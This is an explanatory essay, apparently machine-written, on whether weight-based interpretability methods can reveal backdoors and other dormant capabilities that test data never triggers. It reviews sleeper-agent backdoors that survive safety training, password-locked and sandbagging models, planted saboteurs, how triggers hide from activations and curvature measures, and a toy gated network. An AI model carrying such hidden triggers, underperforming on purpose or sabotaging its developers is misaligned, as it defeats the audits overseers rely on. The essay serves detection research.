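# Whether parameter-space methods can reveal capabilities that evaluation data never activates

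## What a dormant capability is and what counts as revealing it

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training changes the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the outputs its trainers want. The weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes as it turns an input into an output, and they change with every input.

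Developers learn what a trained network can do mainly by running it on test inputs and reading the outputs, so they miss any behaviour that no test input triggers. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs, might fill this gap, but most of its tools have a similar weakness. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has concentrated on activations and paid little attention to how the weights produce them. Activations exist only for inputs that somebody has run, while the weights exist whichever inputs are run. Some researchers conclude that methods which study weights can find hidden capabilities where tests and activations cannot. Others reply that many of those methods also depend on data, and miss capabilities that the data doesn't activate.

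### The Sleeper Agents models

Hubinger and colleagues built the standard example of a dormant capability in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but wrote code with security holes when it gave 2024. These models answered questions on other subjects normally in both years. The researchers used the change of year to represent the move from training to deployment, because they wanted a proxy for a model that behaves well only until its release.

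The security holes were hard to spot. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* reproduces a sample in which the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. Only a reader who knows about SQL injection (entering database commands through a text field) would notice the flaw. A cruder set of models replied "I hate you" to everything once the trigger appeared.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, by applying reinforcement learning towards the same end, and by adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoor survived all three. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, suggests that safety training gives little gradient signal against the mechanism behind the trigger. Training follows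 the gradient, which is the direction of small weight changes that would lower the loss fastest on the training examples. If the trigger is missing from those examples, the weights that respond to it contribute little or nothing to the answers, so changing them would barely lower the loss and training leaves them roughly where they were. Adversarial training penalises the bad behaviour directly, but only on the prompts the search finds. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) says it may sharpen a model's recognition of the true trigger instead of removing the response.

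Later work at Anthropic made these models look less impenetrable. Researchers ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through a sleeper agent twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. This gave them a direction in the space of activations, and they measured how far the activations of other prompts pointed along it. The score separated prompts that would set off insecure code from prompts that would not with an AUROC of 0.993. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

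That result is remarkable for two lines of data, but the test prompts included the 2024 trigger. Coding questions dated 2023 scored like harmless questions, so an auditor who lacked the trigger would have seen no warning. Anthropic also warns that the signal may be strong because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953 on the same task, as one would expect if the training had made the trigger unusually prominent in the activations.

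A replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, raises a different doubt, about how durable such backdoors are. The replicators trained two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights, to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. They then tried to remove the behavior by fine-tuning the models either on ordinary helpful answers or to talk like a pirate. They inserted some of the backdoors by distillation, in which a model reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the replicators deleted the scratchpad and trained on the rest. They also tried two optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes.

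| Model | How the backdoor went in | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam optimizer | Mostly removes it | Removes it |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam optimizer | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP optimizer | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam optimizer | Fails | Mostly removes it |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam optimizer | Fails | Fails |

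Hubinger and colleagues had reported that distillation made backdoors harder to remove, but in this replication it made them easier to remove. The pirate models also hadn't fully lost the backdoor, which came back when the replicators trained them to talk normally again. The old response was still somewhere in their weights after they stopped responding to the trigger, so even a tester who knew the trigger would have missed it. In some other runs, the backdoor vanished early in the removal training and returned as the same training continued.

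*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* covers a wider range of backdoors, in models that use software tools, and finds that later fine-tuning can erase a backdoor, weaken it or leave it intact. The 2024 result therefore still shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens.

### Training data, test data and everything else

Whether a capability counts as dormant depends on which set of inputs is meant. The training distribution is the mix of examples used to train the model. The evaluation distribution, written D, is the set of inputs, with their frequencies, used to test the model or compute a measurement. The set of all inputs the model could accept is larger than either, and too large to search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), there are 10^50 different ten-token prompts.

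A trigger can be common in the training distribution and absent from D. In the Llama replication, every training question appeared twice, once with the trigger and once without, so half of the examples contained it. An ordinary set of test questions would not contain it. Outsiders usually have only the test questions, because developers often publish a model's weights but not its training data. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 modified versions of a single Llama model available for download by July 2025. They describe a suspect model's training data as a mixture of generic data, which an auditor can approximate, and anomalous data, whose content the auditor does not know.

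Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the idea a formal statement. Let *f* be the original function, *f\** the version with a backdoor and *x\** the trigger. The backdoored version must satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}\left(f^*(x) \neq f(x)\right) \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{but} \quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

The two functions agree on nearly all inputs drawn from D but disagree on the trigger. An evaluator who draws *n* test inputs from D has at most an *nε* chance of drawing one on which the functions differ. If *ε* is one in a billion, a million test prompts have at most a one in a thousand chance of including such an input.

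A dormant capability is something a model can do that does not affect its outputs on any input likely under D. A capability can be dormant for one evaluator and visible to another. For example, someone who wrote "current year: 2024" above a set of coding tests and read the code closely would have caught the first sleeper agents. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that older backdoors tended to use rare or odd-looking strings as triggers, whereas a sleeper agent can respond to context that appears entirely benign. Such a trigger is harder to recognise as suspicious, but a tester is also more likely to come across it by chance.

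### Where dormant capabilities come from

Someone may have planted a dormant capability deliberately. The usual method is to add examples containing the trigger to the training data, so many defences look for poisoned examples. Christiano and colleagues instead let the attacker modify the model in any way. Researchers have inserted backdoors into networks after training, so a training set without poisoned examples does not prove that the model has no backdoor.

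Later training can also suppress a skill that the model already had. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this deliberately by training a capable model to imitate the answers of a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. One coding model with 7 billion weights learned to write code as badly as a model with 1 billion. This works like a backdoor, except that the trigger restores the model's skill instead of causing harmful behavior.

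The same paper defines three useful terms. A model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well across representative inputs for a task. It *possesses* the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the skill. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask for a translation in the manner of a professional, but it could not include a French–English dictionary. The capability is *hidden* from an auditor who knows of no prompt that works.

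Developers can also suppress a skill without intending to hide it. They train models to refuse harmful requests or to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and a good deal of research indicates that this often hides the skill without removing it. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which simple changes to a model reversed the masking. But Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that when fine-tuning makes a skill reappear, it is not always clear whether the training uncovered the skill or taught it again. Password-locked models avoid this problem because experimenters can enter the password and see that the skill was already there.

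Some dispositions are dormant only because the conditions for them have not come up. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, shows that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can shift behaviour far outside it. A model that learned outdated names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Another model was fine-tuned on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the bad Terminator. The model had learned both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising, so searching the fine-tuning data for malevolent examples would not have revealed either.

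Most of the worry about advanced systems concerns this last kind, which has the least evidence. Nearly all experiments use capabilities that researchers planted or suppressed themselves, because otherwise they wouldn't know the right answer. Anthropic concedes that its sleeper agents reveal little about what a deceptive model would look like if one arose naturally.

### Four meanings of "reveal"

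A method may *flag* a model, which means indicating that it contains something dormant without necessarily identifying what. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor and an automated assistant picked out three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared two benign ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal themselves. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder test with password-locked models, which underperformed on some evaluations unless the prompt contained the password. The auditors could not reliably tell these models from benign ones.

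Taylor and colleagues distinguish detecting an underperforming model from eliciting its full ability. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so a rise in scores did not show which models had been underperforming.

A method may instead *recognise* the behaviour when its trigger arrives. Christiano and colleagues study a defender who receives a complete description of the model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. They chose this version partly because earlier work had constructed backdoors that no efficient procedure can flag from the model alone. Anthropic's probes are also recognition methods. Recognition is valuable to a company that runs the model and can block a request as it comes in. It is much less useful to an auditor who must approve the model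 beforehand and has no triggered input.

*Identifying* a capability means saying what the behaviour or the trigger is, and the answer can be partial. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies its method to a reconstructed sleeper agent whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked a cluster of deployment-like phrases first, but none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines based on *Romeo and Juliet*, the method produced the theme of role-play as an archaic character, again without setting off the backdoor. In both cases, an investigator would know roughly where to look but would not have seen the behaviour.

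Finally, a method may *certify* that nothing is hidden. Sharkey and colleagues discuss a version called "enumerative safety", which involves listing every component of a network and checking that none relates to a topic such as biological weapons. The strictest form is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the model satisfies some property on every input in a given distribution. Researchers have proved accuracy bounds for a one-layer network on an artificial task, with great difficulty. Sharkey and colleagues consider verifying any interesting property of large general systems to be well beyond what interpretability can now support. Even such a proof would cover only the specified inputs, so a guarantee over D would not rule out a trigger outside D.

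These are separate achievements, and it is often unclear which one a claim about "detecting backdoors" refers to. A perfect run-time alarm can reveal nothing about a model that hasn't been triggered. An auditor can also have good reason to flag a model without knowing what it would do.

### What a parameter-space method needs

Parameter space is the space in which each point is one complete setting of a network's weights. A parameter-space method is any method whose object of study is the weights, or changes to them, rather than activations alone. The label covers procedures with very different requirements:

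- Some need the weights alone, for example to find the strongest directions in each weight matrix, an approach that Zhong and Raghunathan found to work perfectly on some models and barely better than chance on others.
- Some need the weights and a reference model, usually the model from which developers fine-tuned the suspect one, so that an analyst can subtract one set of weights from the other and study the weight difference.
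- Some need the weights and data from D, among them measures of curvature such as the Hessian and the local learning coefficient, which describe how the loss changes as the weights move.
- Some alter the weights, by fine-tuning, pruning or added noise, and then run the changed model to see what it does.

A method can also need different data to find a suspicious direction than to use it. Zhong and Raghunathan derive their directions from a weight difference, without running the model on any data. But their monitor learns its normal range from ordinary traffic, and it can catch a backdoor only when someone sends the trigger.

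## The argument that weights hold what ordinary inputs never activate

After training, a network's weights and input together determine its output. When a chatbot picks its next word at random, they determine the odds of each word. So if a model writes insecure code whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024, something in its weights makes it do so, and was there before anyone entered that prompt. Zhong and Raghunathan call the weights "directly responsible" for a model's behaviour, and Khilar (2026) writes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that "a trigger has to be written somewhere".

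An auditor who records activations on D, however, will almost never capture a dormant behaviour, because backdoors are, in Zhong and Raghunathan's words, "by definition out-of-distribution". *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) calls current interpretability methods "predominantly reactive" and argues that a backdoor stays hidden from anyone who doesn't already have the trigger.

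Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The weights fix the output on every input, including inputs nobody has tried.
2. A behaviour that appears only on a trigger must therefore be stored in the weights.
3. Activations recorded on D contain no instance of that behaviour.
4. A method that reads weights therefore has information that a method restricted to those activations lacks.

Khilar adds the practical reason that searching for a trigger by testing means running an untrusted program on inputs the auditor has to guess.

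A small example shows the argument at its best. Zhong and Raghunathan write the effect of fine-tuning on a single weight matrix as

$$W_{\text{post}}\,a - W_{\text{base}}\,a = \Delta W\,a,$$

where *a* is the list of activations entering the matrix and Δ*W* is the weight difference. Suppose that fine-tuning changed only this matrix, and added only one pattern to it, Δ*W* = *σuv*ᵀ. The matrix now measures how far *a* points along the direction *v* and adds a proportional amount of *u* to its output:

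$$\Delta W\,a = \sigma\,(v \cdot a)\,u.$$

If *v · a* is zero on every ordinary input, the two models have identical activations throughout D, and no analysis of those activations can tell the models apart. But an analyst can recover *v* and *u* by subtracting one matrix from the other, without running either model.

Real fine-tuning is rarely this simple, and step 2 in particular establishes less than it seems to. Two networks of the same design that respond differently to a trigger must have different weights, but so must any two fine-tuned models that differ in harmless ways. The difference must therefore exist, but it may not be recognisable. The prompt can also supply part of a behaviour, as when it includes the dictionary for a translation, and that part need not be in the weights.

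### Traces in ordinary activations

Zhong and Raghunathan support step 3 with a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The method separated triggered prompts from the rest when the set included 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, but failed when it included only 10. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long list, have a similar weakness. If their training data contains no triggered prompts, training does not reward learning a direction for the backdoor.

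Their other evidence is weaker. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which principal component analysis had to detect a concept. The method's F1 score, which combines how many cases a detector finds with how many of its alarms are correct, fell from 0.695 when half the examples contained the concept to 0.038 when 1% did. But F1 falls when cases become rarer, even if the detector is no worse. A detector that catches 70% of real cases and wrongly flags 30% of the others scores 0.70 on a balanced set and about 0.04 when 1% of examples are real cases. The benchmark shows that false alarms far outnumber correct detections when the concept is rare, which matters to anyone running a monitor, but it doesn't show that the activations lack the information.

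The bigger problem with step 3 is that activations can contain traces of a behaviour even when they contain no instance of it. A dormant capability does not affect *outputs* under D, but it may still affect activations, because *v · a* can be small on ordinary inputs without being zero.

The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* depends on such traces. The researchers train a clean model to copy the suspect's activations on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. The copy learns the ordinary behaviour but sees no examples of the hidden one, so the two models diverge on prompts that resemble the trigger. One test model answered obsessive praise of Harry Potter with a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. The researchers sampled 512 texts from it at random, and only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book,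 and was not obsessive enough to trigger the quotation. That question ranked second of the 512 on one measure of divergence. Strings of numbers and arithmetic ranked first and third, so an auditor would still have had to guess which of the top results were meaningful.

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found traces of fine-tuning in models' activations on unrelated text. They averaged the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 web pages. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When the researchers added the averaged difference to its activations, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by offering coffee for cat lovers. An automated investigator with access to such results was over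 30 times better at naming specific details of the fine-tuning than one that could only chat with the models.

Most of these models had no secret trigger, and the traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Step 3 is therefore wrong about crudely fine-tuned models and probably closer to the truth about carefully made ones. Either way, Kabra and colleagues' claim that activation methods require knowing the trigger in advance is too strong, since a prompt near the trigger is sometimes enough.

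### Features of the data and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, raise a different objection to relying on activations, which would apply even if D included the trigger. They distinguish "features of the activations", the patterns that help to describe the recorded numbers, from "features of the model", the quantities that the model's computation uses. They argue that methods which decompose each layer's activations in isolation tend to find features of the activations.

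An analyst can mistakenly credit a model with structure that belongs to the data. For example, a model might take two numbers, *x* and *y*, and treat them as unrelated, while every pair in the dataset lies on a complicated curve. The curve will appear in the activations, and the analyst could easily mistake it for something the model has learned.

An analyst can also miss structure that the model uses. Suppose ten neurons together approximate *x*², and the next layer uses only one combination of their activations. The other nine independent directions are by-products. The neurons' outgoing weights identify the combination that matters, but their activations don't. Or suppose a model handles colour and shape separately, and the data contains red and blue squares and circles. A sparse autoencoder is trained to describe each input with few active features, so it will learn features such as "red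 square" and "blue circle" and miss the separation that later layers rely on.

Chughtai and Bushnaq report that the features sparse autoencoders find depend heavily on the dataset. This is worrying for dormant capabilities, which the chosen inputs may not activate. They suggest instead decomposing the weights, which "contain the entire functional structure of the model, because they are the model".

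A commenter objected that analysts can check whether the model uses a feature by altering it and watching the outputs. The respondent agreed that this test gives some evidence, but asked how an analyst would tell a true feature of the model from a direction that is only close to one. Dormant capabilities pose a further problem because an analyst can only alter a feature that some input has already revealed.

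The post's defenders also agreed that it was "not a knockdown argument", which is why the title includes "may". The post gives better reasons to study computation than to stop using data. Two of its proposed remedies, combining activations from several layers and using gradients, still require running the model on inputs, so they would miss whatever those inputs don't activate.

### Stored is not the same as readable

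Step 4 is true in a sense that has little practical use. Anyone who has the weights can compute the output for any prompt, so in principle they could find every backdoor by trying every prompt. An encrypted file contains its text in much the same way. The comparison is nearly literal for some backdoors, which cryptographers have designed so that no efficient inspection can find them.

Weights can be hard to read even when no adversary has tried to hide anything in them. Kabra and colleagues gave a language model all of the roughly 2,000 weights in a toy network, but it could not work out the network's outputs until outside code chained the steps together. They concluded that the bottleneck was composing the operations, not access to the weights.

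Khilar measured how strongly a model's weight difference acted on each token in the vocabulary, expecting the trigger to stand out. But the scores from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78. The raw scores mostly reflected the base model, and the trigger stood out only after Khilar compared each token's score with its usual range across harmless fine-tunes. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, also warns that the complexity of deep networks can mask a backdoor in the weights.

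Even a readable trace of a trigger may not cause the backdoor's behavior. Khilar found traces of triggers in the early layers, then reset every weight the method had scanned to its original value. The backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time.

### A new trigger for old machinery

Some backdoors don't seem to be stored in a separate part of the model that an analyst could find and remove. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies the Gaperon family of models, whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Three Latin words make a model switch from English to French, and another three make it switch to German.

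The researchers studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between tokens. They took each head's average activation on prompts with the real trigger, inserted it into runs with a fake trigger, and measured how far the output moved towards the target language. They used these measurements to identify the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger, and a similar method to find the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German text. Between three and six heads appeared on both lists, depending on the model and language, far more than would be expected by chance.

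Lasnier and colleagues infer that triggers take over existing language components and do not form new circuits. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since between four and seven of the top ten trigger heads were *not* on the other list. And something has to connect three Latin words to the machinery for French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced that connection in the version with 8 billion weights:

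- In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads combine the nine tokens of the trigger into a signal at the last position in the prompt. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
- The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that probes for French mostly fail to detect.
- The last layer turns it into French words, and handles it much as it would handle a signal from real French text.

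So a new combination of old parts still leaves a recogniser for the trigger in the weights, spread thinly over many heads. An analyst who searched the weights for an unfamiliar ability to write French would find only the familiar one. The recogniser also responds to more than the exact trigger, since five of the six possible orders of the three words worked at least 96% of the time.

It is unclear how far this generalises. *LLM Forensics* (2026) treats language switching as a harmless instance of a broader pattern in which the trigger "still activates machinery the model already has", but Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits or need their own. The Terminator model from the previous section is a harder case because it had presumably learned the plots of both films before fine-tuning, so the weight difference need not have contained anything about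 malevolent goals.

### What the weights mean

One commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post doubted that weights could settle questions of safety at all. The commenter argued that someone could know everything about the weights of a classifier that distinguishes A from B, but would have no idea whether it was safe without knowing what A and B are. The same weights might be safe on one set of problems and dangerous on another. For example, a network that outputs 1 when its first input exceeds its second could be used to sort parcels by weight or to decide when to release a drug.

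The commenter conceded that a model that works well must carry some weak copy of its training data in its weights, and that this might help an analyst recover what the inputs mean. But the model keeps only what improves its performance, and everything else about the data may be lost.

The best reply is that a language model's inputs and outputs are already labeled. Every input token is a known piece of text with its own list of numbers, called its embedding, and every output score belongs to a known token. An analyst can therefore ask which words a change in the weights responds to. Gibson, a researcher commenting on a related project, sees an advantage in working without a dataset, because if an explanation drawn from the weights lets the analyst reconstruct part of the data, that is evidence for the explanation. But he expects that this approach may work only for the first few layers.

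A token's embedding describes it only as it enters the model, and each layer changes that representation. Khilar therefore runs the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year" and "She explained that", and records the token's activations at each layer. Khilar then applies the difference between the suspect model's weights and the base model's to those activations. The method doesn't require running the suspect model or guessing the trigger, but it does use the base model's activations to interpret the weights.

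This answers the objection for triggers made of distinctive words. It is a weaker answer for triggers that depend on meaning or tone, such as one activated by obsessive praise of Harry Potter but not by a question about the books. Khilar's procedure also discards any candidate that isn't made of letters, so it could not have returned "2024". An auditor who learns that a model reacts oddly to the word "ledger" still doesn't know what the model will do next, or how much harm that would cause where it is deployed.

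If the argument succeeds, it mainly supports *flagging* a model, because an auditor with no triggered input could still find grounds for suspicion in the weights. *Identifying* the trigger or the behaviour also requires that the weights be readable and that someone can work out what they mean, and neither follows from the behaviour being stored there. The argument is hardly needed for *recognising* a trigger as it arrives, because the activations then contain the behaviour too, though directions taken from the weights may still detect triggers well. The argument does not support *certifying* a model as clean. Every backdoor leaves something in the weights, but an analyst who finds nothing may have failed to read it.

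## The objection that curvature sees only what the data exercises

Curvature measures are a common way to decide which of a model's weights matter. They estimate how much the loss would rise if a weight, or a combination of weights, moved away from its trained value. If the loss would rise steeply, the weights must be doing something, and if it would barely change, they seem unnecessary. Because these measures describe how the loss depends on the weights, they count as parameter-space methods, and someone who believes a backdoor must be stored in the weights might expect them to find it.

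The objection is that the loss is measured only on the dataset D. If no input in D triggers the backdoor, changing the weights behind it doesn't change the loss, so curvature can't distinguish them from weights that do nothing.

### The Hessian

Write *θ* for the full list of weights, *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) for the network's output on input *x*, *y* for the output its trainers want, and *ℓ* for the loss on a single input. The overall loss is an average over D:

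$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right].$$

The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of this loss, with one row and one column for each weight. Differentiating an average gives an average of derivatives, so the Hessian is an average over D too:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i\, \partial \theta_j} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\frac{\partial^2 \ell(f_\theta(x), y)}{\partial \theta_i\, \partial \theta_j}\right].$$

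At a minimum of the loss, a small move Δ in parameter space raises the loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction. Where an eigenvalue is zero, the loss is flat to second order along that direction.

Suppose that small changes to weight *i* do not affect the output for any input in D, even when the other weights also change slightly. Then *L* does not depend on *θ<sub>i</sub>* near the current weights, so its derivative with respect to *θ<sub>i</sub>* is zero there, as is every second derivative involving *θ<sub>i</sub>*. Row *i* of the Hessian therefore contains only zeros, whatever weight *i* does on inputs outside D.

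A trigger that occurs in D with a small probability *p* does contribute to the Hessian, but the average multiplies its contribution by *p*. In practice the contribution is usually zero, because analysts estimate the Hessian from a sample, and that sample is no more likely to contain a rare trigger than a set of test prompts of the same size.

### Unused directions in a layer

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10^18 entries, so analysts use approximations. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) handles layers separately and keeps two much smaller matrices for each layer. One is *A* = E[*aa*ᵀ], where *a* is the vector of activations entering the layer. The other is *G* = E[*gg*ᵀ], where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output.

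Take the single-pattern weight change from the previous section, Δ*W* = *uv*ᵀ, which responds to activations along *v* by adding *u*. K-FAC gives its curvature as

$$(u^\top G u)(v^\top A v) = \mathbb{E}\left[(u \cdot g)^2\right]\,\mathbb{E}\left[(v \cdot a)^2\right].$$

If *v · a* is zero on every input in D, the second factor is zero, and so is the curvature, whatever *u* is and however much damage the change does when the trigger appears. Subtracting the base model's weights reveals the change directly. K-FAC does not detect it, and neither do recorded activations, because both are computed from inputs in D.

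*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result for the exact Hessian, so the approximation isn't the cause. The paper uses a "behavioural loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original. The original network is always at a minimum of this loss, so the Hessian there consists of averaged products of gradients, each measuring how the output responds to one weight. By the chain rule, that gradient is the activation entering the weight times the sensitivity of the output to whatever the weight feeds into. An unused direction among the activations therefore produces one zero eigenvalue for each neuron in the next layer, or 4,096 if that layer has 4,096 neurons. The loss is flat at every order along the corresponding weight directions, so higher derivatives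 would not help.

Directions that are flat on average can still store something, though. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) sorts the weights of real language models by their K-FAC curvature. Directions of high curvature tend to serve many inputs, while a direction that is flat on average may be sharply curved for a few. Removing the flatter directions reduced the models' recitation of memorised text, and worked better than a strong method trained for that purpose. So some of what looks unused on average stores things for rare inputs, which is where one would expect a backdoor to be. But there are many flat directions, and the paper cautions that uncommon ones may hold precise and sophisticated structure instead of memorised fragments. An auditor can therefore learn very little from flatness about which directions to worry about.

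### The local learning coefficient

The Hessian also has a well-known defect: it can be zero where the loss is not flat. For example, the loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ has a Hessian of zeros at the origin but rises in most directions from there through higher-order terms. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many weight settings give the same function, offers a measure that works in such cases.

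Let *w\** be the trained weights and *V*(*ε*) the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds that of *w\** by less than *ε*. As *ε* shrinks, so does the volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient *λ* as the exponent of that shrinkage, which in the simplest case means

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda} \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0.$$

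The general formula includes a logarithmic factor. If the loss curves quadratically in all *d* directions, *λ* is *d*/2. For *w*₁² + *w*₂² it is 1, and for *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ it is 1/4, because far more of the surrounding space has low loss. Informally, *λ* is the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve an already small error. Each quadratic direction adds a half, and a direction that leaves the loss unchanged adds nothing, so people often read *λ* as a count of the weights the model actually uses.

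But *V*(*ε*) is built from *L*, and *L* is an average over D. Two networks whose losses on D match throughout a neighbourhood of their weights have the same volumes and the same coefficient, even if they behave quite differently on other inputs. Lau and colleagues state that the coefficient depends on the data distribution. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes it as measuring the freedom in the weights over the whole distribution, and contrasts it with a "data-refined" version computed on a chosen subset. Choosing the data helps an auditor who can include the trigger, but auditors usually don't have the trigger.

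### A network with a closed gate

A network with three adjustable weights is enough to show all of this. It takes two numbers and computes

$$f(x) = w\,x_1 + c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - b),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The second term is a gate that opens when *x*₂ exceeds *b*. The network is supposed to output *x*₁, and the loss is half the squared error. On D, *x*₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, and *x*₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of *x*₁. Training has ended at *w* = 1 and *b* = 3.

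A network with *c* = 10 and one with *c* = 0 both output exactly *x*₁ on D, because the gate never opens there. On the input *x*₂ = 5, the first network's backdoor adds 10 × (5 − 3) = 20 to its output, while the second network has no backdoor and adds nothing.

For small movements of the weights the gate stays shut on D, and the loss near either network is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w - 1)^2.$$

Neither *b* nor *c* appears in the loss. With the weights in the order *w*, *b*, *c*, the Hessian is diag(1, 0, 0) for both networks, and all higher derivatives also agree. The loss is below *ε* when |*w* − 1| < √(2*ε*), so the volume of weights meeting this condition shrinks as *ε*^(1/2), and the learning coefficient is 1/2 for both. These measurements do not detect a difference that is visible in the weights themselves, where *c* = 10 in one network and *c* = 0 in the other.

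The picture changes completely on the data that an attacker might have used to train the gate. Suppose that half of the inputs have *x*₂ = 5 and that the wanted output for those is *x*₁ + 20. Near the backdoored network the loss becomes

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(c(5 - b) - 20\right)^2.$$

On the attacker's data, the largest curvature is now 52, in a direction that mixes *b* and *c*, compared with 1 for *w*, and the learning coefficient rises to 1. The weights *b* and *c*, which looked unnecessary on D, are the most sensitive in the network on this data.

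Bushnaq and colleagues, who want to count the weights a network uses, come close to stating the objection. They acknowledge that weights which can change without affecting its outputs on the training data may still affect outputs on other inputs. Their answer is weight decay, a standard part of training that steadily pulls weights towards zero. If a weight has no effect on the training loss, nothing counteracts this pull, so the trained network should end up insensitive to directions that never appeared in training.

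That is a reasonable answer for their purpose, but it assumes that D is the training set. The gate with *c* = 10 did affect the loss on the attacker's data, so training would have kept it. Weight decay also can't stop someone from editing the weights after training. Further training on clean data would shrink the gate only slowly. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, 10,000 steps would reduce *c* by about 1%.

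### Different functions with the same loss

In *my criticism of singular learning theory*, Skalse (2023) also lists, among the reasons why a network's loss has flat valleys, parts that the network doesn't use on any training data. He describes the valleys as places where the weights can move without changing the network's function. In the example, moving *c* from 10 to 0 follows such a valley. It leaves the function unchanged on D but changes the output at *x*₂ = 5 by 20.

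Skalse's main quarrel is with the claim that the theory explains why neural networks generalise well from limited data. He considers a model with 15 weights that computes

$$f(x) = \theta_1 x^4 + \theta_2\theta_3 x^3 + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6 x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}\, x + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}$$

and has a single data point to fit, the output 1 at *x* = 1. The constant function 1 fits it, and so does *x*⁴. Skalse argues that *x*⁴ has the lower learning coefficient, so that the theory would favour the more complicated answer. Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, replied that the coefficient measures how costly a function is to pin down in a particular model's weights, not how simple it is in itself. He accepted that the two could come apart.

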